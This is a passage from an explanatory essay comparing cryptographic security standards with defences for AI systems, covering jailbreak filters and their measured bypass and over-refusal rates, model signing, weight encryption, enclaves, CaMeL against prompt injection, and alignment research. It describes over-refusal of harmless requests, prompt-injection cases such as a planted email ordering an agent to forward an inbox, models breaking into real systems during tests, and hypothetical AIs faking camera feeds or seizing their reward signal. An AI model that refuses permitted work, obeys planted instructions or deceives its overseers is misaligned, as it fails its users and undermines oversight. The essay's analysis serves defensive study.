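Cohen and his colleagues certified correct answers for 49 percent of test pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, at a distance of 0.5. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and others raised this to 71 percent by using a second network to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. Their certified share fell to 54 percent at a distance of 1 and 13 percent at a distance of 3. Without protection or attack, their classifier, which had about 300 million parameters, was right on about 89 percent of pictures.

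Within the certified distance, the guarantee holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power, unlike the security of AES. It has a small chance of being wrong because the defender estimates p from a sample. If the defender accepts an error chance of one in 1,000 and all 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, R is about 3.8σ. Reducing the error chance to a cipher's 2^-128 lowers R only to about 3.1σ.

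Using 10 million copies instead of 100,000 takes a hundred times the computing but extends the distance R by only about a quarter, from 3.8σ to about 4.8σ. Stronger noise also increases R, but it hides the picture and makes the classifier less accurate.

A certificate for small pixel changes also does not apply to many other attacks, such as rotating the picture or covering part of it with a sticker. Text is even harder to certify, because the number of words changed is a poor measure of how much the meaning changed. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence, while a paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning. Companies that run chatbots have relied mainly on training and filters, which they can test but not certify.

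### Filters around language models

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a language model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most of the harmful requests in an area, such as biological weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a defence with two extra models. An input classifier checks the user's request, and an output classifier checks the reply as the main model writes it. Both learn from examples that another model generates from written rules about what to allow.

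According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. This is a large improvement, but 4.4 percent is about 2^-4.5, whereas the chance of guessing an AES-128 key in one try is 2^-128. If every jailbreak attempt had an independent 4.4 percent chance of success, an attacker would have better than even odds of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts.

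*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compared four generations of Anthropic's filters. Paid testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a bypass as serious if it worked on at least six of them.

| System | Attempts | Serious bypasses | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | Real traffic refused |
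|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, better one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The probe in the last system applies a simple formula to values the main model has already calculated, so it adds almost no computation. It sends about 5.5 percent of conversations to the classifier that needs more computation. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this system and found their one serious bypass after 30 hours. Nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions.

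The fall in cost is well established, but the gain in security over the older systems is less certain. If the last system had been no better than the first, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious bypasses on average, and testers would still have found one or none about 12 percent of the time. Paid testers also found no single jailbreak that worked on all eight questions in the third system, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort.

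If filters failed independently, a company could gain security by stacking them, much as it could by lengthening a key. Each filter with a 4.4 percent miss rate would add 4.5 bits, and 29 of them would reach a combined miss rate of 2^-128 at 29 times the cost of one. But an attacker looks for a request that gets past all the filters, and filters trained on similar examples tend to miss the same requests. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a classifier overlapped less in their judgements than two classifiers did, and that combining them worked better, but nobody knows how to make 29 filters that fail independently.

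Tests of newer models have produced very different attack success rates. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that automated attackers succeeded on 5.4 percent of simple hacking tasks, compared with 56.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. AI4I, an Italian research institute, tried 7,826 harmful requests on the same two models in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). According to its summary of the study, the best attack had a success rate of 6.1 percent on Fable 5 and 11.5 percent on Opus 4.8. The two tests nearly agree on Fable 5 but differ fivefold on Opus 4.8 because they used different tasks and attackers. Neither rate is a good guide to what an attacker with a new method could do. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that adaptive attacks defeat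 defences for language models, much as they had defeated defences for image models.

### The price of false refusals

Extra rounds slow a cipher only slightly, but a more cautious filter blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but that the filter blocks anyway, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Fable 5 had a much larger margin than any earlier model. When the filter blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, so Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests.

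Anthropic also launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a reporter for Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?", the question was switched to the weaker model. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced new filters that reduced such switches by about 85 percent, though professional work in virology and drug design still triggered them. Fable 5.1 has fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model is better at hacking.

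Average refusal rates do not show which users are refused most often. The 0.05 percent in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison is 500 refusals per million requests, and most of the million have nothing to do with weapons. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (2026) measured refusals on 100 harmless prompts chosen as counterparts to harmful ones. The model refused 8 percent of them without a safeguard and 26 percent when a second model screened requests. A toxicologist may therefore be refused every day by a system that never refuses most of its users.

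### Disagreement over what counts as a break

Cryptographers can usually agree that a break has happened, even when they disagree about whether it matters. Whether a model has been jailbroken can itself be disputed. In June 2026, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published screenshots of Fable 5 apparently giving help with hacking and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and produce meaningful help.

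A second dispute that month began when Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone for more than two weeks. Anthropic later argued that the bypass had provided nothing dangerous because weaker models could do the same things. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

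Anthropic then published a draft scale with five levels of jailbreak severity, somewhat like the four grades that Aumasson proposed for attacks on ciphers. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. In one hypothetical example, a jailbroken model discovers Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used software library. This would have been serious in December 2021, before any other tool could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it. The operation count of an attack on AES doesn't depend on what other tools exist, so Anthropic's scale is closer to Lampson's estimates of risk than to a security level.

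### A theorem about filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, asked whether a fast filter can always protect a slower, more powerful model. The team included Shafi Goldwasser, one of the founders of modern cryptography. Their main theorem makes three assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the model. Its designers may try prompts on the model while building the filter, but they have no access to its parameters.
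- Harmless prompts vary widely, and the filter must let nearly all of them through.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. Such a puzzle is quick to make and hides a message that nobody can read without a set amount of computing.

Under these assumptions, for any such source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that no fast filter can distinguish from the harmless ones. Any fast filter therefore has to let the harmful prompts through or block the harmless ones too.

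The third assumption is a hardness assumption like those behind public-key cryptography, but here it helps the attacker. The original time-lock puzzles relied on factoring, but cryptographers have since built others from lattice problems, so the theorem would still hold if RSA were broken.

Checking the model's replies does not always solve the problem. Ball and colleagues proved a similar result for output filters, including ones that run for longer than the model. The result applies only where harm is hard to recognise, as in a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. A filter can still detect replies that are obviously dangerous.

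The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that any company has built one. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may be contrived, but warn against dismissing it for that reason. A flaw in programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network also looked artificial until 2016, when a thief used it to steal more than $60 million.

Their conclusion that safety cannot come from filters outside the model goes further than the theorem. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every model, but it doesn't show how often a real filter will fail or what resources an attacker would need. It also leaves several defences open. A company could use a filter as powerful as the model, though it would have to pay for both and find a reason to trust the filter. It could train the model itself to refuse, or read the model's internal values, as Cunningham and colleagues' probe does.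 It could also restrict what the model is able to do, using permission checks that don't depend on what a prompt means.

### Making misuse rare and costly

Most people who build filters would accept that a filter can't meet a cipher's standard. Anthropic considers complete resistance to jailbreaks "probably impossible" and tries to make jailbreaks difficult, limited in effect and quick to fix. Lampson made the same argument about door locks.

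There is good evidence that filters make models harder to jailbreak. AISI tested two leading models released six months apart and found universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in both. The first took an expert 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness, and the second took more than seven hours and a new method. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI reported that it broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at an estimated cost of under $300 each, but found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol at an estimated cost below $14,000. Since FAR.AI tested all four in the same way, much of the difference probably comes from the developers' choices. AISI likewise found that protection depended mostly on how much effort a company had put into it.

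These prices may fall. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. AI4I's attacking program needed no human expert, and when it succeeded, it usually did so within one or two rounds of revision. If 1,000 people share a jailbreak that cost $14,000 to find, the cost works out to $14 each. Attackers can also use the least protected model that is good enough for their purpose.

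Developers can respond much faster than the users of SHA-1 did. Anthropic replaced its filter within weeks of the Amazon report. But a new filter helps only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. Once the developer publishes the parameters, anyone can switch off the filters and cheaply undo the model's training to refuse, and the developer can't recall the copies.

AISI makes a more modest case for imperfect safeguards. The cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly, so systems without good filters will eventually have dangerous abilities. Strong safeguards on the most capable models delay this and give governments and companies time to prepare, for example by repairing software before attackers can find its flaws cheaply.

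Whether a delay or a higher price is enough depends on the harm. A filter that stops most attackers and makes the rest work for several days may be well worth its false refusals when the threat is ordinary computer crime. But a single success in building a biological weapon could be catastrophic, and a government weapons programme could easily afford $14,000.

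## Weight signatures, encryption and permission checks: the small parts around a model

A thief who copies a model's weights (its parameters) can run it without the developer's filters, so developers also depend on more conventional parts: signatures that reveal changes to the model's files, encryption that keeps the weights secret, programs that check what a model may do, and barriers that confine it. None of these depends on interpreting language, so engineers can specify them more exactly than a filter.

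### Signing a model file

A model is a collection of files, including the weights, the settings and a table for turning text into numbers. Someone who downloads it can't tell by looking whether a third party has altered a few of its billions of weights. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard way to check. The publisher does three things:

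1. Compute a hash of every file, for example with SHA-256.
2. Put the hashes in a list called a manifest.
3. Sign the manifest with a private key and publish the signature next to the model.

The recipient hashes the downloaded files, compares the results with the manifest, and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. If someone changed a single bit of one weight, that file's hash will not match. If they changed the manifest too, the signature check will fail.

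The recipient also has to know who owns the key. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes one solution, in which a certificate authority links the key to the signer's identity and a public log records the signature. A forger who deceived the authority would still have to leave an entry in the log, where the real publisher could notice it.

Signing comes close to meeting a cryptographer's standard. Failure is defined exactly, as the check accepting a file that the publisher did not sign. The security rests mainly on a hash function and a signature scheme, which are tiny compared with the model, and everyone who uses them benefits from the same research. Hashing a one-terabyte model at 2 gigabytes per second takes a little over eight minutes. A hash twice as long might add a few minutes, but it would raise the work of finding a collision from 2^128 to 2^256. The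 main nuisance is repetition. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that every transformation of a model requires new hashes and a new signature.

As with contracts, a collision helps only someone who prepares both files. A dishonest publisher could make two models with the same hash, give the harmless one to reviewers and ship the other.

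Replacing a weak signature scheme is fairly easy because the signature is separate from the model. A publisher worried by the December warnings about elliptic curves can sign the same manifest again with a post-quantum scheme. Recipients then have to stop accepting the old signature, a step that took years with SHA-1.

Many recipients do not check signatures. NVIDIA signs each model version in its catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that companies running such models still have to set up the check by hand. The signature does not protect operators who skip this step.

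A valid signature shows only that someone with the private key signed these files, not that the model is safe or that the publisher trained it as claimed. If an attacker adds training examples that teach a model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears, and the publisher unknowingly signs the finished model, every later signature check will still succeed. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, notes that current signatures cover neither the training data nor the model's answers, so a chatbot's user cannot verify which model replied. The draft proposes a chain of signatures from data to answer. This could show which data the publisher used, but someone would still have to judge whether the data was good.

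### Encrypting the weights

Encrypting stored weights is an ordinary use of AES. One of the 3 GHz processor cores described earlier could decrypt a terabyte with AES-256 in about five minutes. A thief who copies the encrypted file without the key gets nothing useful.

But nobody can run a large model while its weights are encrypted. An Anthropic paper on confidential inference explains that the computation needs full access to the weights, the inputs and the outputs. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow for large models. The owner therefore has to release the key to the machine that runs the model, and security then depends on who else can read that machine's memory.

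RAND (2024), a US research organisation, gave two reasons to concentrate on protecting weights. They are valuable because a thief would get the result of everything spent on training, including a reported $78 million of computing for GPT-4, and could run the model for less than a cent per thousand words. They are also easier to protect than most secrets. The largest models take up terabytes, and most employees and programs need only a model's answers, so a company can provide an interface that makes copying the weights difficult. By contrast, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation may give away a training technique.

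RAND defined five levels of security. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 5 is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, drafted requirements for level 5. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Their main requirements include:

- a network with no connection to the outside world;
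- a smaller isolated zone for the weights, which runs only tested and signed code;
- two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between buildings, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic;
- a physical limit on how fast data can leave the zone.

The two encryption devices follow the same reasoning as hybrid schemes. The limit on outgoing data works differently. A terabyte is 8 × 10^12 bits, so over a link that carries a million bits per second, a thief would need

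8 × 10^12 / 10^6 = 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

The same link can carry 125,000 characters of text per second, which is plenty for a research team that only wants answers. But if the company halves the link's speed, the thief needs twice as long and the researchers get half as much data. A longer cipher key makes an attack harder without restricting its users in this way.

### What enclaves protect against

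Secure enclaves, or trusted execution environments, are another way to protect weights in use. Chipmakers build them into the hardware to keep a program's memory encrypted and hidden from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. Before releasing the key, the owner of the weights asks for an attestation, a signed report on the hardware and software that will receive it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's recent graphics processors release their session keys only after these checks succeed.

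Enclaves slow a model down very little. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites a slowdown of under 7 percent for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. It explains that manufacturers achieved this partly by giving up resistance to physical attack.

In 2025, researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves, including keys that sign attestations, using physical access to a server, SecurityWeek reports. Someone with an attestation key can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one, and an owner who trusts the attestation will send it the weights. The researchers exploited the way the chips used AES, which always encrypted the same data in the same place to the same result, and did not break AES itself. According to SC Media, the equipment was cheap, and neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix.

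An enclave can therefore help against a remote hacker or a curious administrator, but the owner has to trust whoever has physical control of the machine. Graphics processors have had other problems. The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes an attack that corrupts a processor's records of where it stores data, letting the attacker read or change anything in its memory.

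Enclaves also lack the open review that gave people confidence in AES. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* calls NVIDIA's system proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Thiergart and colleagues expect new security features in chips to take years, so replacing a faulty design would be slow. Once someone has copied the weights, the owner can't recall them the way a bank can cancel a stolen key.

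One response is to make the trusted part smaller. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research to rank possible projects by importance. Wider use of enclaves came fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module built specifically to hold weights came eighth. A module with one narrow job would be easier to specify and examine than a general-purpose processor, but no such module has yet faced the kind of public attack that AES did.

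### CaMeL: checking permissions outside the model

An agent is a model that can use tools, for example to read email or make payments. Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. The agent receives its user's request and the attacker's text as one stream of words, and may follow either. Training and filters reduce the danger, but *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) argues that stopping 99 percent of attacks is a failing grade, because attackers will look for the other 1 percent.

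*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper by Google DeepMind researchers, introduced CaMeL, which puts the protection in an ordinary program outside the model. In Willison's example, a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. An attacker who wrote that email could include a false address for Bob and an order to forward the whole inbox.

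1. A planning model sees the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it untrusted.
3. A second model reads the email and returns an address. This model has no tools, so the order to forward the inbox has no effect.
4. The interpreter labels the address untrusted as well, because it came from the email.
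5. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies the policy for outgoing mail, which requires a trusted recipient. The false address isn't one, so the interpreter asks the user to approve it.

Willison proposed the two-model split in 2023. It stops the attacker from adding steps to the plan, but the reminder could still go to the false address. CaMeL's labels and policies prevent that.

Untrusted data therefore cannot make a CaMeL agent take an action outside its plan, and policies limit what data the planned actions can use. This guarantee is much more exact than a promise to block harmful requests, because nobody has to define harm. But an attacker's email can still make a summary misleading, and CaMeL assumes that the user's own request is honest. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) consider this assumption risky when users can be tricked into pasting in an attacker's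 words.

The protection also stops agents from finishing many legitimate tasks. Most measurements use AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. Tallam and Miller cite an early result, while *SecureClaw* (2026) and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) report later tests.

| Source | Tasks and set-up | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
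| Tallam and Miller | AgentDojo, strict policy | 67% |
| *SecureClaw* | 97 tasks, adapted version of CaMeL | 30% |
| Garby and colleagues | 16 banking tasks, policies off | 67% or 71%, depending on the model |
| Garby and colleagues | The same tasks, policies on | 37.5% |

The rows come from different models and versions of CaMeL, so only the last two are directly comparable. Sixteen tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but turning on the policies cut completion roughly in half. Many ordinary tasks violate a sensible policy. Paying a bill that arrived as a file, for instance, means sending money to an account specified in an untrusted file.

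CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median task took 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output text with CaMeL as with no defence, which would nearly triple its cost.

None of the 629 attacks in *SecureClaw*'s test of CaMeL succeeded. This alone is weak evidence, because even if those attacks were a random sample of what real attackers will try, the true success rate could still be about one in 200. CaMeL's design is a better reason for confidence, as long as the interpreter and the policies are correct.

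Someone has to write those policies for each tool, and Tallam and Miller warn that a company with hundreds of tools will accumulate inconsistent rules. CaMeL's designers acknowledge that users have to specify and maintain policies, and that people who are asked for approval too often start agreeing to everything. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, still finds such rules hard to think through. All CaMeL's users can share one interpreter, but each organisation has to decide who may receive its files.

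### Flaws in the checker and attempts to prove it

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter labels a variable as secret when secret data causes the program to change it, but not when the data causes the program to leave it unchanged. A plan with the wrong structure could use an unchanged variable to reveal whether a bank balance is above a certain amount. CaMeL can also retry a failed plan without carrying the labels over, so each attempt may leak another yes-or-no answer. Twenty such answers are enough to identify a balance of up to a million dollars to the nearest dollar, because 2^20 is just over a million.

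They responded by designing a small programming language for agents and proving in Lean that its labels prevent secret data from affecting public results in every program written in it. The guarantee doesn't cover cases where secret data stops a program from finishing or where the program makes an explicit exception. With policies turned on, their agent completed 75 percent of the banking tasks using GPT-5.2. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs.

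In both of those runs, the user had told the agent to read a file and make whatever payment it specified, and an attacker had replaced the file. The agent had made an exception that let the file's contents control the payment. Without exceptions, the attack fails, but so do some legitimate payments, and completion fell by 10 to 13 points in the two models tested with and without them. Tracking labels cannot resolve this, because the user did ask the agent to follow the file's instructions. The proof also depends on developers labeling every source correctly and putting a check on every sensitive tool.

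Another problem appears when agents give work to one another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction to email them to an outsider. The coordinating agent included the summary in its message to a third agent, which treated the whole message as a request from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added the email to its plan. Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules, but the combination was insecure, just as combining two secure protocols can be insecure when they share keys.

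The repair sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, so that a planning model never receives the data. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent separately, and never with the repair. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the attacks were probably not very strong. On a separate set of industrial tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered completion by an average of 21.6 points, and the repair lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, these two losses were only 13.4 and 0.85 points, so they may shrink as models improve.

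*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the plan before the agent uses any tools. Suppose a company requires approval before its security agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only on reaching that step, perhaps after a long investigation. CaMeLoT turns the plan into a diagram of possible states and searches every path for one that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it sends a description of the path to the planning model, which tries again. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about the whole task, such as closing every incident ticket that the agent opens. CaMeL cannot easily express such rules because it checks one action at a time. CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

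### The boundary around an agent

An isolation boundary can limit the damage if an attacker takes control of an agent or the agent misbehaves. Operators often run agents in a virtual machine, which a hypervisor separates from everything else on the computer. Digital built a hypervisor for the VAX. A kernel that enforces this separation can be small enough for engineers to verify, as they did with seL4.

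A completely isolated agent is not very useful, so operators open network connections and give it credentials, such as passwords and access keys. A proof about the hypervisor does not cover these decisions. In Tallam and Miller's example, an agent in a sandbox that permits email can follow a planted instruction and email out confidential data without breaking through any barrier.

Configuration mistakes have already defeated isolation. Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its models had broken into real systems during four security tests, after a misconfiguration left supposedly simulated environments connected to the internet. A verified hypervisor would not have helped, because the settings allowed the connection.

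Some settings are simple enough to check. "Nothing leaves this machine" is an exact requirement, and an operator can test it by trying to connect to the outside before starting the model. Unplugging the cable, as Thiergart and colleagues require for the most sensitive networks, is simpler still. But RAND points out that most commercial models have to be online to serve customers, and every permitted connection complicates the requirement. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. For example, an agent that may read customer records and post on a public website can publish the records.

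The leaders whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked better permission frameworks for agents third in importance, ahead of enclaves, and ranked formal verification ninth. One of the report's authors runs a company that sells tools for overseeing agents, but the ranking fits the incidents, in which the hypervisor was not the weak point. Thousands of companies can share the cost of verifying one hypervisor, but each has to review its own connections and credentials, and repeat the review whenever an agent gets a new task. An operator can correct a bad setting within minutes of noticing it, but cannot undo what the agent has already done to someone else's computer.

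## Worst-case guarantees for alignment: proposals and objections

Permission checks and isolation limit the damage a model can do, whatever it is trying to achieve. Alignment research aims to make the model itself act as its developers intend, mainly by changing how they train it. Some alignment researchers want to judge training methods much as cryptographers judge ciphers, rejecting a method as soon as anyone can describe a plausible way for it to fail.

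### One method, many models

The best argument for this standard is that developers could study an alignment method carefully once and then reuse it, much as they reuse a cipher. A developer who finds a good training method can apply it to every later model, and competitors can copy it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers have to repeat safety tests for each new system, which tempts them to cut corners. Once people had written good safety requirements and built tools to verify them, checking another system would take much less work.

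Developers who share a method also share its flaws. Suppose there are 100 powerful models, each with a 1 percent chance of a hidden flaw. If every developer uses a different method and the flaws are independent, one model will be flawed on average, and people can use the other 99 to help contain it. If every developer uses the same method, there is a 99 percent chance that no model has the flaw and a 1 percent chance that all of them do. The average is still one, but in the bad case nobody has a sound model. The shared method therefore deserves far more study than any single model would.

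The AES cipher computes the same function on every machine, but a training method can give different results with a larger network or new data. Years of success with current models may therefore be weak evidence that a method will work on future ones.

### Christiano's search for counterexamples

In *My research methodology*, Paul Christiano (2021) looks for a training method that would prevent AI from being "egregiously misaligned", whatever large networks turn out to learn. He uses the term for an AI that strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He proposes a method and tries to tell a plausible story in which it fails. If he can, he repairs or abandons the method. The method must also produce models that can compete with unsafe ones.

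Three of his examples build on one another:

1. **Human feedback.** An AI predicts what its cameras would show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI chooses the plan with the best rating. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do. It finds a plan that secretly takes over the cameras and shows them a pleasing fake.
2. **AI assistants for the raters.** The assistants point out consequences that people would miss. But the AI may have learned its picture of the world through a search too complex to divide into pieces that assistants could repeat. They then have no access to what it knows about events off camera, such as which program is running on a computer, and the fake still works.
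3. **Understandable models.** The developers search only for models of the world that people can follow and use to make the same predictions. Suppose the best predictions come from simulating atoms. Explaining how the atoms relate to human affairs would make the model longer without improving its predictions, so the search leaves the explanation out.

Christiano found that the third story was inconsistent, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer. When he replaced the atoms with simpler concepts that people would still find alien, the difficulty returned. Working out the details of a failure story can therefore show that it is wrong, but nobody can run the story as one can run an attack on HAWK. When the researcher Rohin Shah asked how compelling a story had to be, Christiano answered that he treats one as plausible until something proves it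 implausible.

This is much vaguer than the coin-toss game for ciphers. Christiano replies that modern cryptography also began with stories about how someone might learn something about a secret. Researchers gradually turned these into exact definitions, such as semantic security, which requires that an encrypted message reveal nothing useful about its contents. He concedes that a story about the world can never be as precise as a mathematical object.

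Christiano put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 percent. Even if one were found, he expected the case for its safety to rest on convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a flaw, rather than on a proof. Cryptographers rely on the same kind of evidence for AES, but they have much more of it. Christiano also expected the practical work that followed to take far more effort than the theory.

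### Estimating rare catastrophes

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, later took up a more mathematical problem. It plans to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

The obvious way to estimate a model's failure rate is to run it on many random inputs. If a million trials produce no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about three in a million, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a model used a billion times a day would fail about 3,000 times a day.

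ARC hopes to calculate the estimate from the model's weights. A toy case shows why this can be better. Let

f(x, y) = 3x + 4y + 5,

where x and y are independent random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The formula shows immediately that the average of f is exactly 5. Averaging 10,000 random trials would typically give an answer about 0.05 too high or too low. ARC's "matching sampling principle" proposes that for every network architecture, some method of this kind does at least as well as sampling. ARC has an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network.

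If the plan worked, it would give alignment something like a security level. But the principle concerns average performance over random networks, and trained networks are far from random. Training a model to lower its estimated risk also favours models that fool the estimator. ARC therefore wants an estimator that withstands adversaries, which most defences for image classifiers failed to do.

### Yudkowsky's security mindset

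In *AI safety mindset*, an encyclopedia entry he edited with others, Yudkowsky (2017) makes a broader case for borrowing from computer security. Success is harder to achieve and recognise in cryptography than in bridge building, because a cryptographer needs a design that withstands every attack, while a bridge builder only needs to find one that stands. Yudkowsky groups advanced AI with cryptography because a capable AI searches through its options for whatever scores best. Its designers are therefore implicitly claiming that no option they have overlooked scores higher than the one they want.

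Yudkowsky's main example is AIXI, a theoretical reward-maximising agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Hutter imagined that people would control the reward signal and use it to train the agent. Nick Hay, one of his students, noticed that AIXI could get more reward by seizing the signal for itself. This behaviour follows from the agent's definition, so it would not be a malfunction. Yudkowsky values formal proposals partly because their inventors can't escape a criticism by saying they meant something else.

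Another example concerns a password program inside a fortress. Its builder has proved that it replies only "Yep" or "Nope", and that it says "Yep" only to the correct password. But the program compares passwords one character at a time and stops at the first mistake, so a guess with more correct characters at the start takes slightly longer to reject. If the password has 20 lower-case letters, an attacker who can measure the delay has to try at most

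20 × 26 = 520 guesses,

repeating each one often enough to average out random delays. Without the leak there would be 26^20, or about 2 × 10^28, possibilities. The proof is correct, but the builder proved the wrong thing.

Yudkowsky concludes that designers should fix even exotic flaws, because a strange failure shows that they misunderstand their own design. He compares this with NASA, which would not accept a space probe that crashed only when seven planets lined up.

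Yudkowsky does not think people could reliably contain an AI far cleverer than they are. He writes that an expert asked for an operating system that must stay secure for a century, with the world at stake, should answer, "Please don't have the fate of the world depend on that." In his view, the first line of defence has to be an AI that does not want to cause harm, with barriers only as a precaution.

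### Is training an adversary?

Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, denies that computer security is a good guide to deep learning. The mathematical rules that adjust a network's parameters do not look for weak points in a defence the way a burglar or codebreaker does, so Pope sees no reason to presume that a training method will fail just because most new ciphers do. He also thinks that large models have become much better at inferring what people intended from a limited set of examples.

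Critics reply that training is still a search for a program that scores well. If developers choose the wrong score, the resulting program may work against them, even though the training process is not itself adversarial. The critics conclude that developers need to look for exploitable mistakes before training starts. Pope accepts that a misaligned AI would be an adversary once it existed. He and the critics still disagree about how often ordinary training produces one, which nobody can determine by imagining a worst case.

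Pope's objection is strong against the claim that alignment must be as hard as designing a cipher, but weaker against Christiano's method, which checks only whether a failure is possible. It also doesn't apply to people who try to jailbreak finished models, since they are adversaries in the ordinary sense.

### "Show me what you've broken"

Schneier wrote that anyone can invent a security system that they themselves cannot break, so people who call a system secure should first show what they have broken. Yudkowsky would ask the same of anyone who claims to be an expert in AI safety. Arbital's *Show me what you've broken* extends the advice to anyone who wants to demonstrate competence in the field.

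A commenter objected that modern cryptography does not work this way, "except perhaps for the design of ciphers". The most anyone can usually hope to say about a cipher is that nobody could break it, but the commenter thought people could say much more in the rest of cryptography and in alignment. The reply was that breaking established systems earns prestige and demonstrates competence throughout computer security. This didn't answer the objection, because a good way to recognise experts may still be a poor way to establish that a design is sound. The objection was the commenter's own, and they did not claim to know Schneier's view.

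The objection is right about cryptographic protocols. *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* (2010) describes how cryptographers turn the difficulty of a computation into the security of a protocol. They prove that anyone who broke the protocol could also solve the hard problem. Suppose the problem takes 2^128 operations, and the proof converts an attack on the protocol into a solution with 2^20 times as much work. An attack on the protocol must then take at least

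2^128 / 2^20 = 2^108 operations.

People only have to keep attacking the one underlying problem, instead of every protocol built on it.

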